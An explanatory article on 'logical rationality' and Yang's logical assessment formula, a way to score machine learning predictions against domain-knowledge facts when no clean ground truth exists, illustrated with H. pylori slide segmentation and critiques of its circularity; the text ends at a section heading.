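# Logical rationality: judging predictions by their consistency with domain knowledge when no clean ground truth exists

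## The problem of judging predictions without correct answers

In machine learning, logical rationality is the degree to which a model's predictions agree with prior knowledge of the subject. Researchers use it when they cannot measure accuracy because they lack test cases with known correct answers, called ground truth. Such answers are easy to produce for photographs of cats and dogs. For many other tasks nobody has them, but somebody must still judge the model before a doctor or an engineer relies on it.

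*Handling Noisy Labels via One-Step Abductive Multi-Target Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes one such task at West China Hospital in Chengdu. The model had to find *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that plays a central part in gastric cancer, on stained slices of stomach tissue. Under high magnification, the bacteria look like black dots in messy clusters. Pathologists who boxed the bacteria in a sample patch also boxed areas they found confusing. A digitised slide typically has billions of pixels. Yang and colleagues concluded that experts could hardly ever outline the bacteria accurately by hand, so the team settled for rough polygons around the infected areas. A model trained on such slides can return a much finer outline than the pathologists drew, but there is no better outline to compare it with.

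### Three kinds of missing ground truth

Ground truth can be missing for different reasons, and the reason decides what "accurate" could mean.

Nobody knows the correct answer when a forecast is made, so its accuracy is well defined but can only be measured later. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that measuring a new language model's accuracy as a forecaster means waiting for every question to resolve. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A single outcome is weak evidence about a single forecast, since a 70% forecast is compatible with either result. Some outcomes are never observed. If a court keeps a suspect in jail,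 nobody will learn whether the prediction that the suspect would reoffend was right.

The rules of chess determine whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss under best play by both sides, but for most positions nobody can work out which. Grandmasters can't supply the answer either, because chess engines are far stronger than they are. People can judge an engine by counting its wins over many games, but they can't check whether its evaluation of a particular position is correct, even though a correct answer exists. The same problem arises when correct answers are too expensive to obtain, as when every sample would need a laboratory test.

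The edge of a tumour may have no exact correct position. For *One-Step Abductive Multi-Target Learning with Diverse Noisy Samples* (2021), a study of breast cancer slides, one pathologist tried to exclude everything that is not tumour from the outlines, while another, working on different images, tried to include all of the tumour. Where tumour cells thin out among healthy tissue, pathologists with these two aims could both do their job properly and still disagree about a wide band of pixels. Yang (2021), in *Logical Assessment Formula and Its Principles for Evaluations with Inaccurate Ground-Truth Labels*, holds that in slide analysis the truth is quite often hard to define precisely or does not exist. "Accurate" could then mean agreement with a convention, such as the outline that most experts would accept. Logical rationality needs only a weaker sense of accuracy, which is agreement with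 the statements that hold for every defensible outline, such as that a pixel of empty glass is not tumour.

Yang and colleagues put their bacteria among the targets that nobody can clearly define, which is debatable. A bacterium has a wall, and a better stain or microscope would presumably show where it ends, so the bacteria look more like the chess position, where a correct answer exists but is too hard to obtain. The tumour margin is a better example of a target without a clear definition. Later papers in the same line go further. *LAF-Based Evaluation and UTTL-Based Learning Strategies with MIATTs* (2026) treats the single true target as often "ill-posed or even nonexistent", and *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (2026) questions the prevailing assumption that the target exists objectively in the world. The method does not depend on these views, because a rule about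 the bacteria is just as usable if their true outline exists but nobody can draw it.

### Precision, recall and F1

When the truth is available, the usual way to mark a yes-or-no prediction starts from counts. Take an image patch of 1,000 pixels, of which 100 are really bacteria. A model marks 120 pixels as bacteria and gets 80 of them right. Those 80 are true positives (TP). The other 40 marked pixels are false positives (FP), and the 20 bacteria pixels that the model missed are false negatives (FN). The remaining 860 are true negatives. Three measures follow:

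- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of marked pixels that are right: 80/120 = 0.67.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of bacteria pixels that the model found: 80/100 = 0.80.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 160/220 = 0.73.

The share of correct pixels would be 94%, but a model that marked nothing would get 90%, and its F1 would be zero. That is why people who work with small targets prefer F1.

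Every count above requires knowing which pixels are truly bacteria, and using the rough label instead distorts the counts. Suppose the pathologist's polygon covers 300 pixels, including all 100 that are bacteria, and that 30 of the model's 40 false positives fall inside it. The table scores the model and a flawless outline, first against the true pixels and then against the polygon.

| Answer key | Outline | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
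|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pixels | Model | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| True pixels | Flawless | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Polygon | Model | 110 | 10 | 190 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Polygon | Flawless | 100 | 0 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When predictions are scored against the polygon, the flawed model scores higher than the flawless outline. The polygon is still useful because it correctly rules out bacteria outside it, but an evaluator who trusts it everywhere will reward models for marking too large an area.

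### Truth, rules and self-consistency

In *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) imagine a program that returns −0.5365 for the sine of 12. A tester could look up the true value to test whether the output is correct. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x), the tester could also run the program on π − 12 and see whether the two outputs match. This tests agreement with a rule and doesn't require knowing either value. Running the program on 12 again tests only its self-consistency. A broken program that returned 0 for every input would pass the last two tests and fail only the first.

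Self-consistency and agreement with rules are easy to confuse because many rules also compare a model's outputs with one another, but the rules come from domain knowledge. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. It must then put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, since a team eliminated in the groups can't win the cup. That requirement comes from knowledge of the tournament. Asking the model the same question twice, or rewording it, takes no such knowledge, and a model that gives the same wrong answer each time will pass. Some rules can also be checked on a single output, such as the rule that an outline must stay inside the pathologist's polygon.

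### From test oracles to logical rationality

Software engineers have had this difficulty for a long time. To test a program they need some procedure for deciding whether its output is right. They call the procedure a test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), trace to William Howden's work of 1978. The oracle problem is the lack of a practical one. Barr and colleagues define ground truth itself as an ideal oracle, one that always gives the right answer, and remark that nobody can know it in any but the most trivial cases. A real oracle may stay silent on some inputs, and it can fail in two ways on the rest. It is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A test built on a rule that every correct output must obey is complete without being sound, because some wrong outputs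 obey the rule too. (The vocabulary is not settled. Fluri and colleagues call a test sound when every violation it finds is a real error, which in the terms of Barr and colleagues is completeness.)

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs without a full oracle. They used knowledge of the problem to derive new tests from one the program had apparently passed. In one example, a program that finds the shortest path through a network reports a distance of 34 from point *c* to point *a*. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that no shorter path exists. But the tester can run the program from *a* to *c*, which must give the same length, and on the two halves of the path, whose lengths must add up to the whole. In their example, these extra runs expose a fault in the program. The first rule holds only if every link runs both ways. With one-way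 streets, the return path may be longer, though the halves must still add up. The tester therefore has to know something about the network before choosing a rule, because a wrong belief about it could make a correct program appear faulty.

Earlier work had used identities such as the sine rule to check numerical programs. Chen and colleagues extended the idea to relations of any kind, including inequalities. For instance, a search for two keywords should not return more results than a search for one of them. Segura and colleagues tried this on Google and got about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", as the rule requires. They counted 119 papers on metamorphic testing between 1998 and 2015. *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) reports earlier work in which such relations uncovered real bugs in three machine learning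 tools. Those bugs were in the software, but a trained model can also predict wrongly when its code has no bugs. Fluri and colleagues, who describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing, use it to test the predictions themselves.

Yang and colleagues introduced the phrase "logical rationality" in their 2020 paper on the stomach bacteria, drawing on abductive learning, which combines machine learning with logical reasoning by revising doubtful labels until they fit a knowledge base. They needed a way to compare models without clean labels, so they proposed scoring how far each model's predictions agree with "logical facts" derived from the rough polygons and from what pathologists know about the bacterium. They named this procedure the logical assessment formula (LAF). "Rationality" here describes only a model's outputs, so a model that reached an outline by luck would score as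 well as one that reached the same outline by learning what a bacterium looks like.

### Methods that estimate a hidden truth

Medical imaging already had a well-known way to handle unreliable labels, which was to collect several and estimate the truth from them. *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004) gave the standard method. STAPLE assumes there is one true outline, which nobody has seen, and treats each rater's drawing as a noisy copy of it. Each rater has a sensitivity (also called recall) and a specificity, the share of background pixels that the rater correctly leaves unmarked. The algorithm uses its current estimates of the raters' quality to compute the probability that each pixel belongs to the structure, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the raters' quality, and repeats until the estimates settle. Good raters therefore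 count for more than they would in a vote. Suppose a pixel is as likely as not to be bacteria, one rater with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 marks it, and two raters at 0.6 leave it blank. The odds that it is bacteria are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the one good rater outweighs the other two.

In practice the weighting often matters less than this suggests. Van Leemput and Sabuncu, in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (2014), proved that with many raters, or with large areas on which all raters agree, STAPLE reduces to marking every pixel that more than some fixed fraction of raters marked. With 37 input outlines of brain structures, that fraction averaged 0.14 in the basic version. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) tested STAPLE on simulated images with a known truth and found that it did worst on small structures, a category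 that includes bacteria on a slide. When the structure filled 5% of the image, STAPLE's Dice score (the same quantity as F1, for pixels) was 0.281, against 0.841 for a simple majority vote. At 0.5% the scores were 0.046 and 0.556.

Yang objects to STAPLE's assumption that an exact outline exists, and the objection would stand even if the algorithm worked perfectly. If there is no exact outline, STAPLE will still return one and treat the raters' differences as errors. Rule-based checks can make the same assumption. Fluri and colleagues state that their ground truth is unknown but exists, and a rule about forecasts or chess positions could hardly work otherwise. Yang drops the assumption and requires only "inaccurate targets", labels that are wrong in places but reliable in some respect. In the breast cancer study, two pathologists worked on separate sets of images with opposite instructions.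 STAPLE could not have combined their outlines, because it needs several outlines of the same image. Both sets of labels are still usable, because the areas the cautious pathologist marked are very probably tumour and the areas the generous one left out very probably are not.

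## Turning domain knowledge into facts that can be checked

An evaluator can score a model against an outline that is wrong in places, but must first decide which part to trust. The evaluator then writes down a logical fact, which is a checkable statement about the unknown truth, based on prior knowledge of the subject.

### Facts, relations and laws

Some knowledge concerns a single case. "This pixel is not tumour" gives the answer for one pixel, and checking it takes only the model's output for that pixel. Weaker facts allow several answers. For example, a scan might show that a tumour is between 2 and 4 centimetres wide, but not its exact width. Facts about single cases are easy to check but laborious to collect, because somebody has to look at each case.

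A program can check a relation between cases without anyone inspecting the answers. Such a relation has the form "if the inputs satisfy condition P, their true answers satisfy condition Q". In the shortest-path example, P is that the second query swaps the start and end of the first, and Q is that the two lengths are equal. Once a tester knows that every link runs both ways, the relation holds for every pair of points in the network, and the program can check as many pairs as the tester likes. Most rules about probabilities also have this form.

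Other knowledge constrains how the parts of a prediction relate to each other, such as the temperatures predicted at each depth of a lake. One such constraint is monotonicity, which means that one quantity never falls (or never rises) as another increases. In a calm lake, heavier water lies below lighter water, so density never falls with depth. A cubic metre of fresh water weighs about 999.1 kilograms at 15°C and 998.8 at 17°C. If a model predicts 15°C at a depth of five metres and 17°C at six, the water at six metres would be lighter than the water above it, so at least one of the temperatures is wrong.

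Conservation laws constrain totals, such as the heat a lake gains in a day. Warming a column of water ten metres deep by one degree takes about 42 megajoules per square metre of surface, and a cloudless summer day supplies roughly 30. A model that predicts that the whole column will warm by one degree within a day must therefore be wrong, unless the lake has another source of heat, such as a warm river.

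### Hard and soft rules

A hard rule is always true, so any prediction that violates it is wrong. A soft rule is usually true, so a prediction that violates it may still be correct. "Lake water gets colder with depth" is a soft rule. Fresh water is densest at about 4°C, so in winter a lake can have ice on top and its warmest water at the bottom. The rule that water never gets less dense with depth holds in both summer and winter. However, salty water at the bottom can be warmer than the water above it and still be denser, so an evaluator must either include salt when computing density or apply the rule only to fresh water.

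Evaluators accept soft rules because hard ones often catch few errors. Suppose a model marks 1,000 objects on a slide as bacteria, and 200 of them are something else. A hard rule that no bacteria lie on the bare glass beside the tissue might flag 10 objects, all of them errors. A softer rule that no bacteria lie outside the pathologist's polygons might flag 100 errors and 4 real bacteria that the pathologist overlooked. An even softer rule that all bacteria are black might flag 150 errors and 30 real bacteria that took up little stain.

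False alarms do little harm to a comparison of two models if both trigger them equally often, but they do more if one model is better at recognising exceptions to a rule. In this example, a model that recognises pale bacteria would break the third rule more often than one that misses them, so the evaluator would prefer the worse model.

An evaluator can bring a soft rule closer to a hard one by narrowing it. For example, the rule could rule out bacteria only beyond a margin around the polygon, rather than everywhere outside it. Fewer overlooked bacteria would then count as errors, but the model's mistakes inside the margin would go unscored, because the margin would become part of the undecided region, which the logical facts don't cover.

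### From rough polygons to two targets

Yang and colleagues worked through this process for *Helicobacter pylori*. They had 205 slides from Peking University Third Hospital, each about 40,000 pixels on a side, which they cut into patches of 512 by 512 pixels. Besides the rough polygons, they had three pieces of knowledge about the bacteria:

- They lie in luminal areas, the open spaces inside the stomach and its glands.
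- They look like black dots.
- There is an obvious gradient, or change in brightness, between them and their surroundings.

The team first extracted two claims from the pathologists' polygons: pixels outside them are not bacteria, and pixels inside them are. They then compared these claims with the three pieces of knowledge and judged the first claim almost always correct. They judged that the second had very high recall, since few bacteria lay outside the polygons, but very low precision, since most of the pixels inside were not bacteria.

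To deal with the low precision, they kept both claims and added a narrower one: inside the polygons, black dot-like pixels that lie in luminal areas and have an obvious gradient around them are bacteria "with high probability". They reached this claim by abduction, or inference to a plausible explanation. *Bridging Theory and Practice in Implementing EL-MIATTs* (Yang, 2025) gives the general form, which goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce: if a hypothesis would lead us to expect an observation, and we make that observation, the hypothesis is plausible. Here, if the black specks in an area were bacteria, a pathologist would probably draw a polygon around them. A pathologist did, so the specks are plausibly bacteria. They might still be something else, because abduction, unlike deduction, can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

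Finally, they turned the claims into two inaccurate targets. Target one is the polygon, with every pixel inside marked as bacteria and every pixel outside as background. To make target two, they processed the image inside the polygon in two stages. First, grey thresholding kept the pixels darker than a chosen cut-off, which uses the knowledge that the bacteria are black. Then the Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm that finds lines where brightness changes abruptly, located the bacteria more precisely, which uses the knowledge about the gradient. Neither stage checks whether a speck lies in a luminal area, so that knowledge affects target two only to the extent that the pathologists followed it when they drew the polygons.

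The 1,000-pixel patch from the earlier example shows the result. It has 100 pixels of bacteria, all inside a 300-pixel polygon. Suppose that target two marks 100 pixels, 80 of them correctly.

| Part of the patch | Pixels | Really bacteria | Logical fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the polygon | 700 | 0 | Not bacteria |
| Inside, marked in target two | 100 | 80 | Bacteria |
| Inside, not marked in target two | 200 | 20 | None |

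Target one has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.33, while target two has 0.80 for both. Yang and colleagues take a fact only from the reliable side of each target. The background pixels of target one are "most probably" not bacteria, and the marked pixels of target two most probably are. Both facts are soft rules because they are only probable. The 200 pixels in the last row form the undecided region.

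Yang and colleagues' argument that target two is more precise than the polygon assumes that most pixels in the polygon are not bacteria and most pixels in target two are. Precision exceeds one half exactly when true positives outnumber false ones, so the conclusion follows if both assumptions hold. But they guarantee only that target two's precision is above one half. If 45% of the pixels it marks as bacteria were wrong, it would be a poor basis for grading a model. Yang and colleagues report that target two commonly held more true positives than false ones, but they give no count. A pathologist could estimate the precision by inspecting a random sample of the marked specks, which is much less work than outlining every bacterium on a slide.

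The size of the patches also affects what an evaluator can check. A small patch may lie almost entirely inside a polygon, where no pixel is known to be negative. A model could then mark everything as positive without contradicting the first fact. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason for using patches as large as 512 pixels on a side.

They also trained their model on both targets at once, weighted equally. They proved that, for two common measures of training error, this amounts to training on the average of the two targets. In the example, that average is 0 outside the polygon, 1 for the pixels marked in both targets and 0.5 in the undecided region. A value of 0.5 treats each undecided pixel as having an even chance of being bacteria, although only 20 of the 200 are. The team tested the model on different slides but derived the targets for those slides in the same way, so any systematic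 mistake in target two would affect both the training and the score.

The papers present the steps as mathematical functions, which makes the procedure look more automatic than it was. In the bacteria study, the researchers extracted the claims, compared them with the domain knowledge and revised them by reasoning in prose. Software handled the steps from the threshold onward. The researchers call the method "one-step" because this reasoning happens once, before training, whereas the abductive learning it builds on revises its labels repeatedly as the model learns.

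### When the knowledge about the bacterium is false

All three pieces of knowledge have exceptions. *H. pylori* lives mostly in the mucus covering the stomach lining and in the lining's pits. It also occurs deep in the glands, especially in patients who take acid-suppressing drugs. Bacteria there are still in a luminal area, though a pathologist looking at the surface may miss them. Researchers have also reported *H. pylori* inside cells and in the tissue beneath the lining, which are not luminal areas.

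The bacteria look black because Yang and colleagues used slides with a silver stain. With the routine stain for stomach biopsies, they are a faint pink or purple, so the same threshold would miss many of them. "Dot-like" is approximate because the bacterium is normally a curved or spiral rod. It looks like a dot mainly when seen end-on, although it can become round under stress, such as during antibiotic treatment. The gradient depends on focus. If a scanner records only one layer of the slide, bacteria above or below it have blurred edges. In a dense clump, only the outer edge may stand out.

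Pale or blurred bacteria are exceptions to the three pieces of knowledge about what bacteria look like, but they don't make the logical facts wrong as long as they lie inside a polygon. Target two assumes that anything inside a polygon that fits the description is a bacterium, and it doesn't require every bacterium to fit. A bacterium that doesn't fit is left out of target two and falls in the undecided region, which isn't scored.

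Black, sharp-edged specks that are not *H. pylori* can distort the evaluation. Silver staining also blackens other bacteria and can leave granular deposits that look much the same. If such specks lie inside a polygon, target two labels them as bacteria, and a model that correctly ignores them gets a lower score. The first fact fails in a different way, when the pathologist leaves bacteria outside every polygon. A careful evaluator would therefore focus less on whether all bacteria are black dots than on how often a black dot is something else and how often pathologists overlook infected glands.

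### Multiple inaccurate true targets

Yang (2022), in *One-Step Abductive Multi-Target Learning with Diverse Noisy Label Samples*, extended the four steps from one set of rough labels to several sets with different errors. Yang (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning with Multiple Inaccurate True Targets*, then made such collections the basis of a general framework that is not tied to medical images. The definition starts from a true target *t*\*, which may be impossible to define, and the set SF(*t*\*) of "semantic facts" that describe it. A collection of two or more targets *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ qualifies if:

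- each target contains some but not all of the facts: SF(*t*ᵢ) ⊂ SF(*t*\*);
- together they contain some or all of them: SF(*t*₁) ∪ … ∪ SF(*t*ₙ) ⊆ SF(*t*\*).

Taken literally, such a target can be incomplete but never false. The polygon does not qualify, because it wrongly marks 200 pixels as bacteria. It would qualify if the evaluator kept only the claim about pixels outside the polygon and that claim had no exceptions. Yet Yang then describes the collections that people will actually generate as a "noisy" cover, which probably contains all the true facts and some false ones. An evaluator could believe every fact if the targets contained only true ones, but if some are false, the evaluator needs a way to tell which, and the definition does not provide one.

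To measure the quality of a collection, Yang lists the *m* facts that describe the true target and records which of them each inaccurate target contains. Partial representation is the share of the *m* facts in a single inaccurate target. Collective coverage is the share that appears in at least one inaccurate target. Redundancy is the number of facts that each pair of inaccurate targets has in common, summed over all pairs and divided by the total number of facts in all the inaccurate targets, counting repeats.

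Suppose ten facts describe a tumour. Target A contains facts 1 to 5, target B contains facts 4 to 8 and target C contains facts 7 to 10. Their partial representations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.47. Every fact appears in at least one target, so the collective coverage is 1. A and B share two facts, B and C share two, and A and C share none, which makes the redundancy 4/14 = 0.29. The overall quality is a weighted sum of the mean representation and the coverage, minus the weighted redundancy. If every weight is 1, the quality is 1.18. Three identical targets that each contain the same eight facts would score 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

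The redundancy measure is flawed when collections differ in size. For *n* identical targets it equals (*n* − 1)/2, which is 0.5 for two copies and 2 for five. *LAF-Based Evaluation and UTTL-Based Learning Strategies with MIATTs* defines diversity as one minus redundancy, so five identical targets would have a diversity of −1. The paper also lists full representation combined with full diversity as the best quality, but no collection can achieve both, because targets that each contain every fact must be identical.

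A larger practical problem is that computing coverage requires a list of every fact about the true target, and anyone who could write that list would hardly need the inaccurate targets. Yang concedes that the list would have to come from specialists and that this makes the method hard to apply. *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* adds that the true target and its facts are only formal references, which the algorithms neither receive nor estimate. This avoids assuming that a true target exists, but it leaves nothing to compute coverage against.

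### Using existing models as targets

As a shortcut around these difficulties, Yang has an evaluator run several existing models on the same input and use their outputs as the inaccurate targets, instead of deriving targets from labels and knowledge. The mean of the outputs serves as the "probable true target". At each position, a target counts as containing the fact if it lies within a chosen distance of the mean. Yang drops collective coverage from the quality score on the grounds that the targets always cover their own mean, but this can fail. If two models output 0 and 1 for a pixel and the permitted distance is 0.3, neither output covers the mean of 0.5.

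The argument for the shortcut is that trained models have learned something about the subject, so their outputs are better than arbitrary guesses. Yang compares the mean of these outputs to the consensus of an ensemble, a group of models whose combined answer is often better than its members' individual answers. Combining works when the models make different mistakes. If three models each err independently on 10% of pixels, all three will be wrong on about one pixel in 1,000, but this could rise to one in 10 if they err for the same reason.

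Existing models often have mistakes in common, because their makers train them on similar data with similar labels. Take five spots on a slide, where 1 means bacteria and 0 means background:

| Spot | Truth | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp black bacterium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Bacterium deep in a gland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Stain deposit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
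| Blurred bacterium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Empty mucus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

With a permitted distance of 0.5, models A and B match the mean at all five spots and model C matches it at four. The mean representation is 14/15, or 0.93, although the models are right only 8 times out of 15. The redundancy is 13/14, also 0.93. Agreement between the models therefore raises both parts of the quality score, and with equal weights the two nearly cancel out. Neither figure would change if the stain deposit were really a bacterium, because the calculation doesn't use the true answers.

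*LAF-Based Evaluation* also proposes merging the targets into one with three values: 1 where all of them agree on yes, 0 where all agree on no, and 0.5 everywhere else. It describes the unanimous verdicts as "reliable" and says that using the merged target will never lead to an error being counted as correct. That is true only if the models are never all wrong about the same spot. In the table, the unanimous verdicts are wrong about the stain deposit and the blurred bacterium. If an evaluator used the four unanimous verdicts to mark models, a new model that was right about all five spots would match two of them, while model A would match all four.

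Yang acknowledges that the mean is only as good as the models and suggests weighting them or assessing their credibility to reduce the bias from poor ones. But weighting models by their agreement with the mean favours those that make the common mistakes, and weighting them by accuracy requires correct answers, which are missing. *LAF-Based Evaluation* says that diverse models reduce "shared bias" and lists the need for them among its limitations. Diversity helps if it comes from different training data or methods. But measuring how much the outputs overlap can't confirm this, because a mistake that all the models make looks the same as a correct answer that all of them give.

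The shortcut doesn't refer to luminal areas, black dots or gradients. It tests whether models agree with one another, which is closer to self-consistency than to logical rationality, unless the evaluator adds rules from outside the models. A laboratory could establish that a stain deposit is not a bacterium, so models that all call it one share a mistake, though Yang might answer that shared mistakes can't exist without a true target.

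A later application has a similar weakness, although its targets did not come only from existing models. In *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, Yang describes a project to find bicycle lanes in street images, in which the researchers acted as non-experts. They used a general image-segmentation model to form an idea of what a bicycle lane is, drew rough labels with annotation software and used their own program to generate the inaccurate targets from these. They then trained a new model on the targets and scored it against them. At the checkpoint they selected, the model's overlap with the targets rounded to a perfect 1.0, with 53 pixels counted as errors. This is good evidence that the model had learned the targets, but the score could have been just as high if the researchers had mistaken a parking strip for a bicycle lane.

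In an open peer review of the framework, Asaad Babker (2025) asked for case studies and a comparison with conventional methods on established datasets. The bicycle-lane project is one case study. A comparison on data with independently checked labels would be more informative, because it could reveal mistakes that all the targets share.

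## Computing the logical score

LAF uses inaccurate targets to score predictions in three steps. The evaluator states the logical facts that the targets contain, works out which predictions agree with those facts, and combines the agreements and disagreements into numbers. Yang and colleagues wrote each step as a function with adjustable settings, so LAF doesn't prescribe a particular metric. For the stomach bacteria, they adapted precision, recall and F1.

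### Counting agreement with the facts

The bacteria study has two logical facts. Pixels outside the pathologist's polygon are not bacteria, and the dark specks in target two are. Comparing a model's output with them gives three counts:

- Logical true positives (LTP) are pixels that both the model and target two mark.
- Logical false positives (LFP) are pixels that the model marks outside the polygon.
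- Logical false negatives (LFN) are pixels that target two marks and the model doesn't.

The metrics then have the same form as the ordinary ones:

- Logical precision = LTP / (LTP + LFP)
- Logical recall = LTP / (LTP + LFN)
- Logical F1 = 2LTP / (2LTP + LFP + LFN)
- Logical intersection over union (IoU) = LTP / (LTP + LFP + LFN)

Ordinary IoU is the area that a prediction and the truth share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Yang and colleagues printed the logical version as LTP / (LTP + LFP), which omits the false negatives and is identical to logical precision, and Yang and Bu (2024) repeated it in *Validation of the practicability of logical assessment formula*. This is only a misprint, because the values in both papers include the false negatives. For example, one of Yang and Bu's breast cancer models had 17,619 logical true positives, 6,956 false positives and 1,698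 false negatives. They report an IoU of 67.06%, which is 17,619 divided by the sum of all three counts (26,273), while the printed formula would give 71.69%.

Yang and Bu add a final step in which the evaluator picks the metrics that represent overall performance, and they chose logical F1 and logical IoU. Because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), the two always rank models in the same order, so a reader needs only one of them.

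### A 100-pixel example

Suppose the logical facts establish that 50 pixels of a 100-pixel image are negative and 20 are positive. The other 30 form the undecided region.

| Region | Pixels | Marked by the model | Left unmarked | Logical counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known negative | 50 | 5 | 45 | LFP = 5 |
| Known positive | 20 | 18 | 2 | LTP = 18, LFN = 2 |
| Undecided | 30 | 20 | 10 | None |

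Logical precision is 18/23, or 78.3%, and logical recall is 18/20, or 90%. Logical F1 is 36/43, or 83.7%. None of these figures depends on the model's predictions in the undecided region, but its true F1 does. The true F1 is highest if the model is right about all 30 undecided pixels, so that the 20 it marked are positive and the 10 it left unmarked are negative. It is lowest if the model is wrong about all of them.

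| Undecided region | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out (the logical score) | 18 | 5 | 2 | 78.3% | 90.0% | 83.7% |
| Model right about every pixel | 38 | 5 | 2 | 88.4% | 95.0% | 91.6% |
| Model wrong about every pixel | 18 | 25 | 12 | 41.9% | 60.0% | 49.3% |

The true F1 can therefore lie between 49.3% and 91.6%. If the model is right about half of the undecided pixels it marked and half of those it left unmarked, the true F1 is 71.8%. That may be closer to reality than 91.6%, since pixels are often undecided because they are hard to judge.

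An evaluator can compute the range for any model. If the undecided region has *U* pixels and the model marks *M* of them, then:

- lowest F1 = 2LTP / (2LTP + LFP + LFN + *U*)
- highest F1 = 2(LTP + *M*) / (2(LTP + *M*) + LFP + LFN)

The lowest possible true F1 is the same for all models with the same logical counts, but the highest depends on how much of the undecided region the model marks. The highest is 83.7% for a model that marked none of the region and 93.2% for one that marked all of it. Both limits assume that the logical facts have no exceptions, so the true F1 could fall outside the range if some of the "known" pixels are wrong.

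The logical score also depends on how many facts the evaluator has. Suppose a stricter threshold for dark pixels leaves only 10 known positives, and the model marks 9 of them. Logical recall is still 90%, but precision falls to 9/14 and logical F1 to 75%, even though the model's output hasn't changed. Logical F1 scores are therefore comparable only between models tested against the same facts, and a model that scores 84% on one dataset may be worse than one that scores 75% on another.

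### The *Helicobacter* experiment

Yang and colleagues used 155 of their 205 slides for training and validation and the other 50 for testing. After cutting the slides into patches and discarding the blank ones, they had 30,132 images for training, 7,533 for choosing which version of each model to test, and 10,432 for testing. They trained the same small neural network in three ways. The baseline learned from the polygons alone, another from target two alone, and a third from both with equal weight. The pixel counts are averages per test image.

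| Training labels | LTP | LFP | LFN | Logical precision | Logical recall | Logical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons (baseline) | 776 | 1,550 | 530 | 33.35 | 59.39 | 42.72 |
| Target two | 757 | 348 | 549 | 68.51 | 57.97 | 62.80 |
| Both | 867 | 393 | 439 | 68.81 | 66.37 | 67.56 |

In every row, the true positives and false negatives add up to 1,306, the average number of pixels that target two marks in a test image, or 0.5% of the patch. Switching from polygons to target two barely changed how many of these pixels the network found. Almost all the improvement came from marking far fewer pixels outside the polygons. Training on both targets raised recall and left precision about the same.

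The team also tested nine published methods for learning from noisy labels, which try to discount or correct wrong labels during training. Trained on the polygons, these methods had logical F1 scores of 40.40 to 43.69, not meaningfully better than the baseline. The team concluded that the methods were ill-suited to labels this complex. When trained on target two, however, the same nine methods scored between 65.25 and 69.64, and four of them beat the team's own method, which scored 67.56. Most of the gain therefore came from using target two rather than from the choice of learning method.

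Seven of the nine methods improved further when the team trained them on both targets. The other two got worse, so the team tried them again with weights of 0.4 for the polygons and 0.6 for target two. Both then did better than when trained on target two alone, and one reached 70.85. These two scores are probably a little too high, because the team changed the weights after seeing the test results and only for the methods that had got worse.

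### Training and scoring on the same kind of target

The comparison with the baseline is circular, because the team made target two the same way for the test images as for the training images. The winning network was trained to reproduce the same kind of target that supplied the known positives in the test. The baseline was not, and neither were the nine rival methods when they were trained on polygons. If most of the specks in target two were stain deposits, a network trained on them would learn to find stain deposits and could still win.

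Target two would get a logical F1 of 100% if it were scored as a prediction, even if it contained mistakes. The polygon would too, because it covers all of target two, marks nothing outside itself and isn't penalized for filling the undecided region. A flawless outline of the bacteria could score lower. In the 1,000-pixel patch from the previous section, 20 of the 100 pixels in target two are not bacteria, so a flawless outline would leave them unmarked and get a logical F1 of 88.9%.

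The experiment is still informative because the test slides were new to the network, so it must have learned a pattern that carries over between slides and not just memorised the training images. The drop in false positives outside the polygons is better evidence, because the team drew the test polygons by hand, without a threshold. The baseline marked 1,550 pixels per image outside the polygons, while the network trained on target two marked 348. The baseline had also trained on polygons, so it had the same chance to learn where pathologists see no bacteria.

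Even this result has another explanation. A network trained on small specks will tend to mark fewer pixels everywhere than one trained on large polygons, including outside the polygons. The logical counts don't show how much of the drop came from better judgement, because they leave out the pixels that each network marked in the undecided region.

Comparisons between models that trained on the same targets are fairer. All nine rival methods did better on target two than the plain network, with no advantage in access to it. This shows that they were better at reproducing target two from the image, but not necessarily at finding bacteria. To test whether they were better at finding bacteria, an evaluator would need positive facts from another source. For example, a laboratory could treat a neighbouring slice of the same tissue with an antibody stain for *H. pylori*, which doesn't depend on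 the bacteria being black dots.

### Two newer ways to combine targets

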